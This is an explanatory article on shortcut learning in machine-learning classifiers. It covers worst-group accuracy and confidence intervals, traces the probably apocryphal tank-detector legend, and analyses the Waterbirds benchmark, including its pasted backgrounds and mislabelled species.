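# Shortcut learning: how models fail on rare but legitimate combinations of familiar features

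## What a shortcut is and why an average score can hide it

Shortcut learning is a common fault in which a model learns to depend on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer, instead of the feature the task is about. Its answers stay right as long as the two features occur together, but go wrong when an object appears with an unusual companion, even though each is familiar. Researchers have found the fault in systems that classify photographs, medical images and text. It often escapes notice because the usual measure of a model is the share of test examples it gets right, and a model with a shortcut can score very well.

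Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts pet photographs into cats and dogs, and collects 1,000 labelled pictures. Owners photograph their cats mostly indoors and their dogs mostly on walks, so the collection comes out lopsided:

| Label | Setting | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Indoors | 475 |
| Cat | Outdoors | 25 |
| Dog | Outdoors | 475 |
| Dog | Indoors | 25 |

The animal is the *core feature*, which is what the label is about. The setting is a *spurious cue*, which accompanies a label in most of the training data but is not what the label means. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that scores well on the usual test data but relies on something other than what the task is about. The obvious shortcut here is "indoors means cat, outdoors means dog", which gets 950 of the 1,000 photographs right without using the animal.

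Each row of the table is a *group*, meaning all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious cue. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) formed groups this way in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, including the four in their bird benchmark, Waterbirds. Outdoor cats and indoor dogs are *minority groups*, which break the usual pairing of label and cue and have few training examples. A *group label* is an annotation that records which group an example belongs to. Someone has to add it, because the tag "cat" doesn't indicate whether the picture was taken indoors or outdoors.

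A cat on a lawn is still *in-domain*, meaning within the range of inputs the program is meant for, because the training data include both cats and lawns. It is a *rare combination* because cats and lawns are each common but seldom appear together.

A cue in the data does not always become a shortcut in the model. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, defines a spurious correlation as a label and an attribute for which P(label | attribute) ≠ P(label). In a set of pet pictures where half show cats but 95% of the indoor ones do, the indoor setting and the label "cat" meet this definition. Counting over the data can reveal such correlations, but a trained model may use only some of them, and finding out which ones requires testing the model. The shape of the animal's head also meets the definition, so somebody still has to decide which attributes are irrelevant to the task.

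### Rules that fit the same examples

In *standard training*, the developer chooses the model that minimises the average loss over the training data, where the loss measures how wrong each answer is. Papers call this empirical risk minimization (ERM). The objective does not specify which features the model should use, and many different rules can satisfy it.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a model can learn by the data they work on. Some rules work only on the training data and fail on a *held-out test set*, which is made up of examples from the same collection that the developer kept back for testing. Shortcuts and the intended rule both pass the held-out test, but the intended rule also works when the test data differ systematically from the training data.

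Their demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training images the stars always stood at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. At least three rules therefore solve the task: go by shape, count the white pixels, or go by position. The held-out images had the same layout, so no score on them could tell the three rules apart. A plain three-layer network learned position. When the researchers broke the link between position and label, its performance fell to random guessing. (A convolutional network, whose filters work the same way at every position, could not have taken this particular shortcut, so the result depends on the architecture too.)

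Nothing in the training images shows that shape is the right basis for an answer. Which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder", as Geirhos and colleagues put it, and people tend to forget this because their own expectation is so strong. The researchers propose testing on data that differ systematically from the training set. For example, images with randomised object sizes would expose the model that counts pixels.

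### Other names and a formal definition

Shortcut learning goes by several names. One is "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioners' facial expressions. Other researchers call it dataset bias or confounding. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) found that research under these names had developed separately, and they offer a single definition to unite it.

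One formal definition of a shortcut starts with a set of features F, which may be raw pixels or attributes such as the colour of a wing. A task maps some input features, F_input, to target features, F_target, and the two sets do not overlap. A function c gives every pair of features a correlation between 0 and 1. The input features that are relevant to solving the task as intended form a subset, F_relevant. Any correlation between a target feature and an input feature outside F_relevant is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation.

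Whether a cue is spurious therefore depends on the task, not on how strongly the cue correlates with the label. A spurious cue would still be spurious if it accompanied the label in every training example. If the developer wanted to sort the same photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes, the sofa would be the core feature and the cat the spurious cue.

Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection introduces. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so the link between the two is real. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of sampling. A larger and more representative sample would remove the correlation with the signature but preserve the one with water.

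In causal inference, a "confounder" is a common cause. For example, a bird's build is a confounder if it determines both where the bird lives and which label it gets. Much of the machine-learning literature uses the word for the spurious cue itself, but Steinmann and colleagues recommend reserving it for the causal sense.

Another definition, from *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), calls a feature spurious if it carries information about the target beyond what the core feature carries during training, but none during deployment. This is more exact, but it doesn't fit the pet example well. If the animal's body fully determines the label, the sofa adds no information even in the training data, so it would not count as spurious. The definition suits tasks in which the core feature is noisy or incomplete. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory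 Perspective* (2026) says the field still has no unified formal definition, which seems right.

### The arithmetic of an average

*Average accuracy* is the share of all test examples that a model classifies correctly. It is also a weighted sum over groups:

average accuracy = Σ (share of the group × accuracy on the group)

Take a test set of 1,000 pet photographs with the same make-up as the table, and a model that gets 99% of the common combinations right and 40% of each minority group. The common combinations make up 95% of the set and the rare ones 5%:

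0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.9405 + 0.0200 = 0.9605

The model's average accuracy is 96.05%. On the 50 rare combinations it gets fewer than half right, which is worse than guessing, so the cue is misleading it there. If its accuracy on them dropped to zero, the average would still be 94.05%. A developer who compares two models by their averages could easily choose the model that does worse on rare combinations, because a gain of one point on the common pictures raises the average more than a loss of 18 points on the rare ones lowers it.

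*Worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 40% here. Sagawa and colleagues found a gap of similar size when they trained an image classifier to recognise blond and dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which few blond people are men (blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures). They started from *pretrained features*, the internal representation of a model trained earlier on a large general dataset and reused for a new task. Standard training gave 94.8% average accuracy and 41.1% worst-group accuracy.

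An average accuracy also applies to only one mix of groups. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes training data as a mixture in which each group has a share, and deployment as the same groups with different shares. Suppose an animal shelter uses the pet program, and half of its pictures show cats in outdoor runs or dogs in indoor kennels. Average accuracy drops to 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 69.5%, although the model hasn't changed. However the shares change, average accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy, because a weighted average is never lower than its lowest component. This holds only while the pictures within each group stay the same in kind, and only for the groups that somebody has defined.

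### Ten pictures of an outdoor cat

Worst-group accuracy is often imprecise because the worst group usually has the fewest test images. If a test set contains ten outdoor cats and the model gets six right, the measured accuracy is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval (a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time) runs from about 31% to 83%. The model could fail on most outdoor cats or be fairly good at recognizing them.

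The range comes from the Wilson interval. With p for the measured accuracy, n for the number of images and z = 1.96, its ends are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

which for p = 0.6 and n = 10 gives 0.572 ± 0.260. The more familiar textbook formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down on small samples. If the model got all ten cats right, it would give an interval of zero width, as though ten pictures had proved perfection; the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

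*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared such methods on simulated test results with 3 to 100 questions each. The textbook intervals were too narrow. Even at 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones were reliable. The paper is about tests of language models, but the same calculation applies to any score made of right and wrong answers.

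A developer needs about 370 images to estimate an accuracy near 60% to within five percentage points either way. If rare combinations make up only 5% of a random test set, the set needs about 7,400 images to include that many, and about twice as many to include 370 from each of the two minority groups. Photographing cats on lawns specifically for the test would take much less work. When there are many small groups, the lowest measured score tends to fall below the true lowest accuracy, because the scores are noisy and some groups score worst by chance.

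### Overfitting, a new source and a rare combination

Three situations can produce bad answers from a model that seemed to work, and people often confuse them.

An overfitted model does well on its training photographs but makes mistakes on new ones from the same collection, even ordinary photographs of cats on sofas. A held-out test is designed to detect overfitting, and these mistakes lower the model's average score on it.

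A new source is one that the training set did not cover. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts that arise in practice, includes a task in which a model learns to detect tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is then tested on slides from a different one. The new slides may contain values that never occurred in training, and a held-out test set from the original hospitals cannot measure how the model performs on them.

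A rare combination comes from the same source as the training data, and each of its feature values is familiar. The held-out test set contains a few examples, in the same small proportion as the training set, so errors on them barely change the average score. Koh and colleagues treat this as "subpopulation shift", in which all the test groups occur in training and only their proportions change.

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines the difference between new values and new pairings mathematically. Take a feature z that does not determine the label, with probability p(z) in training and q(z) in testing. If exactly one of these probabilities is zero, the value is missing from one of the datasets, which the paper calls *diversity shift*. If both are above zero but the label goes with z at different rates, p(y | z) ≠ q(y | z), the paper calls it *correlation shift*. In the pet collection,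 95% of indoor pictures show cats, compared with 50% in a test set with equal numbers in all four groups. Every value appears in both sets, so this is purely correlation shift. The distinction matters in practice because most of the training methods compared in the paper beat standard training on at most one of the two kinds of shift.

These problems can overlap. A hospital may appear only rarely in the training data, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, and moving to a new hospital can change both the feature values and how they are paired. A model can also overfit within a single group. In its worst group in the CelebA experiment, the model correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training pictures but only 41.1% of the test pictures. It had fitted that group's training examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones, while its overall held-out score looked fine.

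### Why a list of permitted values does not help

One way to specify what a system is for is to list the permitted values of each attribute. For example, the animal can be a cat or a dog and the setting can be indoors or outdoors, so a cat on a lawn is permitted. But the list doesn't show how often the training data paired those values, and neither do separate counts for each attribute. The pet collection has 500 cats, 500 dogs, 500 indoor pictures and 500 outdoor ones. A balanced collection with 250 pictures of each combination has the same totals, and so does one with only 500 indoor cats and 500 outdoor dogs.

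The gap widens quickly with more attributes. Ten attributes with five values each have only 50 values in total but 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, full combinations. A million photographs could cover at most about a tenth of those combinations. The same ten attributes yield 1,125 pairs of values from different attributes, few enough to check one by one.

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) compared a network's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar combinations of features in handwritten digits. They trained the network on upright digits, described every image by four attributes, and then sorted rotated digits by whether they contained a pair of values absent from training. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the network got 49% right among the 8,317 images whose pairs had all occurred in training, and 18% among the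 other 1,683. This suggests that unfamiliar combinations lower accuracy, but the rotation made all the images somewhat unfamiliar. Early trials also left out one of the four attributes, a machine-made summary of the image's appearance, and found no link between accuracy and whether an image's pairs had occurred in training.

Their measure also records only whether a pair occurred at all, so the 25 outdoor cats count as covered, just as the 475 indoor ones do. To find a rare combination before the model fails on it, a developer has to count how many times each pair occurred, which requires labels for the setting as well as the animal.

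## The tank-detector story and its missing source

The best-known example of a shortcut is a story about tanks that probably never happened as people tell it. In the usual version, the US Army wants a program that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They use half of each set to train a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights. The network classifies the other half without a mistake, but in the Pentagon's own tests it does no better than chance. Eventually somebody notices that the researchers photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

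Lecturers, textbook writers and journalists have repeated this story for more than thirty years. The writer Gwern Branwen spent over five years looking for its source and gathered more than twenty versions in the online essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Almost every detail varies between versions.

### How the details change

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI, seems to have been telling the story by 1991. A similar one appears in an episode of the BBC documentary series *The Machine That Changed the World*, broadcast on 8 November 1991. Dreyfus published the story twice in 1992, in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, an article with Stuart Dreyfus, and in his own book *What Computers Still Can't Do*. The wording is nearly identical, but the article presents the story as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is neural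 network research). Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that the book omits "the legend of".

Fraser (1998) put a version of the tank story on his website. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, told it in 2008, and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, told it in a 2011 video. Heather Murphy's 2017 version in the New York Times came from Tomaso Poggio of MIT.

| Version | Period | What the program had to tell apart | Photographs | Weather or light | How the fault came out |
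|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television, 1991 | A similar story; Branwen gives no transcript | | | | |
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 article | Early days of the perceptron, a simple neural network | Woods with and without half-hidden tanks | Not stated | Tanks in sun | More pictures of the same woods |
| Dreyfus, 1992 book | Early days of neural networks | Forest with and without tanks | Not stated | Tanks in sun | More pictures of the same forest |
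| Fraser, 1998 | 1980s | Trees with and without hidden tanks | 200 | Tanks under cloud | A new set commissioned by the Pentagon |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Not stated | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | 200 | Tanks under cloud | The Pentagon's own tests |
| Minsky, 2011 | Not stated | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | Not stated | One roll of film came out darker | Researchers found out within hours |
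| New York Times, 2017 | Not stated | American and Russian tanks | Not stated | American tanks in sun, Russian under cloud | Analysts realised later |

In every version in Branwen's collection from before 1998 that mentions the weather, the tanks were photographed in sunshine. Fraser, writing in 1998, has them photographed under cloud, as do Yudkowsky and two writers from 2003.

One of those two is a textbook, Null and Lobur's *The Essentials of Computer Organization and Architecture*. It has the same 200 photographs as Fraser's version, with half kept back for testing, and the same joke about the government owning an expensive weather detector, so it probably derives from his text or something close to it. Fraser had warned that his story "might be apocryphal", but the textbook presents it as a real US military project. The doubt was lost when the story was copied, as it was with Dreyfus's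 book.

Other versions are stranger. In one, told in a 2002 lecture at Rice University, the network controls unmanned tanks in the Gulf War, which open fire whenever the sky is hazy. In others, the network has to tell real tanks from plywood dummies, or it relies on the angle of the shadows because the photographer shot the scenes with tanks in the morning and those without after lunch. One man remembers hearing the story told about pigeons in 1984.

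People garble true stories too, so the variation doesn't prove that nothing happened. The lack of a source is stronger evidence against the story. As Branwen points out, the citations behind a true story usually lead back to an obscure original. Here they stop at recent retellings such as Dreyfus's, which cites no source.

### The search for an original

Kaufman first considered a set of military test images collected at Fort Carson in November 1993, which a reader of the forum LessWrong had suggested as the source. The images can't be the source, because the Dreyfus texts are older. Kaufman concluded that somebody had probably made the story up. Even the early tellers called it a legend, although by his estimate the events could have been only five to ten years old, and no one who had worked on such a project had come forward to correct the story. He was also suspicious because the story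 lets its audience feel superior to people who were experts at the time.

In 2017 a commenter sent him a much older paper, *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964), and he withdrew his assumption about the dates. The paper describes a classifier that Kanal and Randall built at the Philco Corporation to detect complex targets in aerial photographs. It used threshold units, which add up their weighted inputs and switch on if the total exceeds a set level. The first layer processed small overlapping patches of the photograph, and further layers combined the results into a decision. Kanal and Randall calculated the weights statistically instead of adjusting them example by example.

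The number of images fits the legend, according to Branwen, but neither the paper nor Kanal's later account of the project mentions a failure. In a 1991 foreword, Kanal recalled that the tank project worked well enough that the Army agency paying for it classified the final reports, although the work had been unclassified until then. The agency then gave a group working on optical filtering the funding it had promised Kanal's team.

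The team had also thought about brightness. A 1962 report that Branwen quotes describes passing the images through a Laplacian, an operation that the team said "eliminates absolute brightness scale". In its simplest digital form, the Laplacian adds up the four neighbours of a pixel and subtracts four times the pixel itself:

L(x, y) = I(x+1, y) + I(x−1, y) + I(x, y+1) + I(x, y−1) − 4 I(x, y)

where I is the brightness at each point. If a pixel has the value 60 and its neighbours are all 50, the result is 200 − 240 = −40. Making the whole picture brighter by 100 gives 600 − 640, which is −40 again. A classifier that receives only these values cannot measure the total light in a scene.

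But sunshine also casts shadows, and a Laplacian preserves the edge of a shadow just as it does the edge of a tank. The preprocessing therefore rules out Minsky's version, in which the perceptron measured total light, but not Dreyfus's, in which it distinguished woods with shadows from woods without them. Branwen adds that the photographs seem to have been taken in similar light, possibly under controlled conditions. That would rule out Dreyfus's version too, but Branwen was judging decades later from the paper, and found its description of the preprocessing hard to follow.

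*Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), a report that the CIA released in 2005, describes another attempt to detect tanks, separate from Kanal and Randall's. The machine swept a slit across each image, measured the resulting signal with ten filters and learned weights from examples. On images outside its training set, it got 88.9% of the tanks and 61.4% of the backgrounds right, or 84.3% overall. If the overall figure counts every image equally, about 83% of the test images showed tanks, and a program that always answered "tank" would have scored almost as well. The engineers suspected that they had over-trained the system by continuing until it made no errors, and their conclusions do not mention brightness.

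This weakens one of Branwen's arguments for tracing the legend to Kanal and Randall, that other Army projects of the kind would have left declassified reports, since at least one did. SRI, a research institute in California, also did related work. *Graphical Data Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation*, an SRI report, describes a small recognition machine with perceptron-type logic and discusses simplifying aerial photographs for such machines.

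### Fredkin's question

In February 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin emailed Yudkowsky to say that the story came from him. He wrote that at a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, someone had presented a paper on training "a random net" to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin recalled saying at the end that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day, and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the net might only have learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

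Fredkin doesn't claim that anyone checked. Branwen argues that Fredkin would have heard about any confirmation and mentioned it, which is reasonable but relies heavily on what a short email leaves out. Fredkin's memory of the weather matches the oldest printed versions, but the legend had been in print for two decades when he wrote, and it may have influenced his memory.

Branwen combines the email and the Philco project into a seven-step history, and the evidence supports some steps much better than others.

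| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Kanal and Randall present their tank work around 1960–1963, with Fredkin in the audience | Partly documented | Their project is on record, and Fredkin remembers a talk about tanks. That it was their talk is conjecture. |
| 2. Fredkin asks whether the net has learned brightness | Documented by one person | His 2013 email |
| 3. The speakers cannot answer on the spot | Conjecture | None |
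| 4. People repeat the remark until the possible flaw becomes a real one | Conjecture | None |
| 5. The story spreads because nobody contradicts it | Mostly conjecture | Kanal recalled that the Army classified the reports and redirected the money. Nobody has shown that the story was circulating then. |
| 6. Tellers invent an ending and supply the details | Documented from 1992 | The versions themselves |
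| 7. The story reaches Dreyfus, who spreads it worldwide | Partly documented | He published it, and later writers cite him. Nobody knows where he heard it. |

Fredkin may have been remembering a different system from Kanal and Randall's. He recalled a "random net" that somebody had trained, which sounds like a perceptron, since perceptrons often had random connections in their first layer. Kanal and Randall instead used statistical methods to design their first layer, and they calculated their weights. The SRI machine fits Fredkin's description better, but there is no evidence that it featured at the Los Angeles meeting.

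The Philco team also didn't fall silent, which contradicts the fifth step. Agrawala's anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints a 1968 paper on automatic imagery screening by Harley, Kanal and Randall. If the man who remembers the pigeon version from 1984 is right, the story also spread by routes other than Dreyfus.

Fredkin's question is still a plausible origin for the legend, and the best candidate so far. Branwen goes further and calls the story "definitely not real as usually told". "Probably not real" seems safer, because nobody can rule out an Army project that left no public trace.

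### What a held-out test could have found

If the usual version of the story were true, its 200 photographs would include 100 of tanks under cloud and 100 of empty forest in sunshine, but none of tanks in sunshine or empty forest under cloud. By the definitions used for the pet photographs, a tank in sunshine would still be in-domain, because the training data contain both tanks and sunny days. However, the combination would be missing from the data rather than rare.

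The half of the pictures that the researchers kept back also has no tanks in sunshine and no empty scenes under cloud. "Cloudy means tank" gets all 100 of those pictures right, and so does a rule that recognises tanks. Photographing another thousand scenes on the same two days would not separate the rules. Worst-group accuracy would not separate them either, because both rules would score 100% on the only two groups in the data.

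Training can't correct the rule either, because a model that goes by the weather makes no errors on the tank photographs, and a developer has no exceptions to give extra weight to. In the pet collection, a model that goes by the setting at least gets the 25 outdoor cats and 25 indoor dogs wrong. The tank story is therefore a poor guide to the more common situation, in which exceptions exist but are few.

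Ten photographs of tanks on a sunny day would have shown whether the model was detecting tanks or weather. A model that used the weather rule would get all ten wrong. A real tank detector with 90% accuracy would get all ten wrong in only about one in ten billion such tests, if its errors are independent.

The ending in which the network does no better than chance does make sense. Suppose half the Pentagon's new pictures contain tanks, a share c of them are cloudy, and the weather has nothing to do with the tanks. The weather rule is then right on cloudy pictures with tanks and on sunny pictures without them:

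0.5 × c + 0.5 × (1 − c) = 0.5

The score is 50% whatever the weather. But in some versions, the network fails as soon as the researchers test it on new pictures. If those pictures came from the same collection, the fault would be overfitting, which Branwen notes some tellers don't distinguish from shortcut learning.

Dreyfus used the story to argue that when a network generalises in an unexpected way, one could equally say that it had been using a different definition of the category all along. This holds up well, since nothing in the 200 photographs favours tanks over weather. He also argued that to generalise as people do, a network would have to share their common sense, and the 1992 article adds that it would need much of the brain's structure and upbringing too. That doesn't follow from the story, because a second day of photography would have removed the problem without giving the network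 any common sense.

### Whether to keep telling it

Branwen wants people to stop telling the story. A legend can't show how common or serious biased data are, and it gives researchers nothing to test their remedies on. It also makes neural networks seem like toys whose failures are funny and easy to diagnose. And it distracts from what Branwen considers the worse problem, a system that pursues a badly chosen goal, which better data won't fix.

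The exact failure in the story has also become less likely. Developers now routinely standardise the brightness of their images and add brightened and darkened copies to the training data. They usually start from a network pretrained on a large photograph collection, and they can draw a heatmap of the regions that influenced an answer. Henderson and Rothe quoted Yudkowsky's version of the story when they introduced their heatmap tool in 2017, and they tried the tool on a picture of a tank. Covering the treads affected the network's answer, while covering the sky made little difference.

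On biased data in general, Branwen cites a 2011 comparison by Torralba and Efros, in which a classifier trained to recognise cars in one photograph collection dropped from 57% to 36% accuracy on cars from another. The loss was large, but the classifier was far from useless. Branwen argues that if biased data regularly ruined real systems, people would have plenty of true examples and wouldn't need a fifty-year-old fiction.

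Some of the best true examples are in Branwen's own list. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, wanted a program that could recognise 54 classes of insects. The specimens were in vials, stored in boxes sorted by class, and his student workers photographed one box at a time. The insects were in alcohol, and the bubbles in it varied from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the answer, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich called it "the oldest mistake in the book" and advised others to randomise even when they don't know what they are controlling for.

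This closely resembles the tank story. Photographing one class at a time made the bubbles correlate with the label, and test pictures from the same sessions would have had the same bubbles. Standardising the brightness would not have helped, because bubbles have shapes and edges. The case also weakens Kaufman's suspicion that experts would have known better, because Dietterich knew the legend and still made the mistake.

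The second case comes from a Kaggle machine-learning competition to identify fish in photographs taken on fishing boats. In a 2017 account that Branwen cites, Gidi Shperber describes how a pretrained network solved the task almost immediately and then failed on the validation set for submissions. The boat in the picture was enough to predict the kind of fish. Pretraining, one of the safeguards Branwen relies on, did not prevent this failure, but the separate validation set revealed it, and no fishery came to depend on the program.

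In the video where he told his version of the tank story, Minsky also described a case of his own. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to tell chorales by Bach from chorales by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that the notes in one bottom corner of the page were enough to separate the two sets. The friend checked and agreed. Lecturers who want an example with tanks can use the Soviet anti-tank dogs of the Second World War. Their handlers trained them on Soviet tanks, and in battle the dogs sought out Soviet tanks instead of German ones, apparently because they recognised the fuel.

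Branwen objects that standard tests caught most of the examples on the list, so they are arguably not tank stories. That is a fair objection to the fish example, but it took a saliency map to find the problem in the insect example. The list also includes a diagnostic program that used annotations on X-rays to identify the hospital, and mistakes of that kind could harm patients.

Branwen also argues that biased data are a self-limiting problem, because every error a deployed system makes becomes a new training example. That works only if somebody notices the error, such as a tank missed on a sunny day, and records the right answer.

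There is good reason to stop using the tank story as evidence, because better evidence exists. Biased data are still common enough to worry about. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the story as Incident 29, "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". One of the three reports attached to the entry is Branwen's essay on why the incident probably never happened.

Another popular example, a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow behind the wolves, came from a deliberate test, though people usually say the result surprised the researchers. Evgeniy Nikolaychuk told it roughly that way in 2017, as a case of a network learning the wrong thing. His source was *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), in which Ribeiro and colleagues presented LIME, a method for showing which parts of an input led to a classifier's answer. As Branwen points out, they trained the wolf-and-husky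 classifier badly on purpose to see whether people would detect the fault. After seeing LIME's explanations, almost all the participants worked out that the snow was responsible, and they trusted the classifier much less. The experiment is good evidence that explanations can help people find a shortcut, but it can't show how often researchers create one by accident.

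## Waterbirds: a benchmark made of four combinations

In the tank legend, tanks never appear in sunshine, so the data contain no exceptions. Waterbirds, a benchmark that Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, contains a known number of exceptions, which lets researchers measure how a model handles them. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. Waterbirds has become a standard test for methods that aim to prevent shortcuts, so it is important to understand what its scores measure.

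### Birds cut out and pasted

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of photographs that each have a species label and a pixel-by-pixel outline of the bird. Sagawa and colleagues counted seabirds (albatrosses, gulls, puffins and others) and waterfowl (mallards, grebes, mergansers and others) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They used the outlines to cut out each bird, then pasted it onto a scene from Places, another photograph collection. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forests.

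| Bird | Background | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | about 3,500 | 73% |
| Waterbird | Water | about 1,060 | 22% |
| Landbird | Water | about 180 | 4% |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 1% |

The training set has 4,795 images. The three rounded counts follow from that total, the 56 waterbirds on land and the 95:5 split.

A rule that uses only the background gets the first two rows right and the last two wrong. Its average accuracy on data with these proportions is 95%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero.

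The dataset also has more than three landbirds for every waterbird, so a program that always answered "landbird" would be right about 77% of the time. For a waterbird in a forest, both the background and the overall scarcity of waterbirds favour the wrong answer, while for a landbird on a lake only the background does. A low score on waterbirds in forests may therefore not be due to the background alone.

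In the test and validation sets, unlike the training set, half the waterbirds are on land and half the landbirds are on water. Developers use the validation set to choose settings such as the length of training. Sagawa and colleagues balanced both sets because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure accuracy reliably. For one model with 63.7% worst-group accuracy, they report a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, which implies about 640 test images of waterbirds on land and a 95% interval of about four points either way. At the training proportions, the test set would have had only about 64 such images, and the interval would have been about 12 points either way.

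A real project would rarely have such a balanced validation set. At the training proportions, the Waterbirds validation set would have contained only about 14 waterbirds on land, and the researchers acknowledge that this would have made tuning a model for its worst group harder and noisier. Methods tuned on the balanced set may therefore look better on Waterbirds than they would in practice.

The balancing also lowers the background rule's average accuracy on the test images to 50%. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set, which brings the average back to 95%. Average accuracies from two papers are comparable only if both use these weights.

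### Memorised exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues trained a pretrained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, for 300 passes through the training set. By the end, the network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On the test set, it reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy.

Waterbirds on land have a weight of only 1.2% in the average, so getting 40% of them wrong costs about half a point.

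The network had memorised the 56 exceptions without learning a reliable way to recognise a waterbird in a forest, much as the CelebA network had with blond men. Two further experiments support this reading. In one, the researchers added a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents a network from fitting every training image. Accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing, while average test accuracy was still 95.7%. When the network could no longer fit every image, it mainly got the exceptions wrong. In the other, they stopped training after a single pass through the data. Average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy 6.7%, close to the scores of the background rule.

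The fully trained network correctly classified 60% of waterbirds in forests, in pictures it had never seen. A network that used only the background would have misclassified all of them, so this one must also have learned something about the birds themselves during the later passes, though not enough to do much better than chance when the background was misleading.

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 25.0% after a single pass and 37.8% with a strong penalty, compared with 41.1% after full training. The CelebA training set has about 25 times as many blond men as Waterbirds has waterbirds on land, but their share of the training set is slightly smaller (0.9%). Having many exceptions evidently doesn't prevent low accuracy on them if the ordinary cases outnumber them heavily enough.

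CelebA consists of ordinary photographs, so pasting can't explain the failure there. However, the researchers could not add blond men to the test set the way they had added waterbirds in forests. Their standard errors imply that the test set contains only about 180 blond men, which leaves worst-group accuracy uncertain by about seven points either way.

### Pasted scenes and wrong labels

Pasting gives researchers control over the cue, but it makes the pictures less realistic. A photograph of a mallard on a woodland path is unusual but legitimate, while hardly anyone will photograph an albatross in a bamboo forest. The cut-outs may also have visible edges, and the lighting on the bird may not match the scene.

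The failure clearly also occurs with natural photographs, which suggests that pasting is not its main cause. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with captions, on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training image. Worst-group accuracy was 23.8%. They then used natural photographs of two pairs of similar species, again with a cue that matched the species in every training image, and worst-group accuracy was about 23% and 19%. The species pairs are harder to tell apart than waterbirds and landbirds, and the results varied by several points between runs, so the close match is partly luck.

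Some labels in Waterbirds are wrong. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, note a known error in which three landbird species are labelled as waterbirds. If these three of CUB's 200 species have an average number of photographs, they make up between 6% and 7% of the photographs labelled as waterbirds. A model that classified every bird correctly would then score only about 93% on waterbirds in forests. A model can score higher by learning to repeat the errors, which are also in the training set.

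The errors are large compared with the differences that researchers use the benchmark to measure. Jo and colleagues compared five training methods that use group labels and found worst-group accuracies from 89.2% to 90.8% on the original labels. Correcting the labels for the three species raised the score of group DRO, the method that minimises the loss on the worst group, from 90.6% to 94.1%. This 3.5-point gain is more than twice the 1.6-point gap between the best and worst of the five methods.

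### Birds in the middle of the picture

Most of the birds are near the centre of the image. In *A^2*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) measured how much this helps a classifier by giving it only a small square covering about 8% of each image. They used features from DINOv2, a family of vision models trained on 142 million unlabelled images.

| What the classifier received | Worst-group accuracy |
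|---|---|
| A square at a random position | 47.4% |
| A square at the centre | 86.3% |
| The whole image | 92.8% |
| A square where a small vision model's attention was strongest | 94.4% |

A method that favours the middle of the picture can therefore ignore most of the background without being able to find a bird. It would do well on Waterbirds but might fail on photographs with the bird at the edge.

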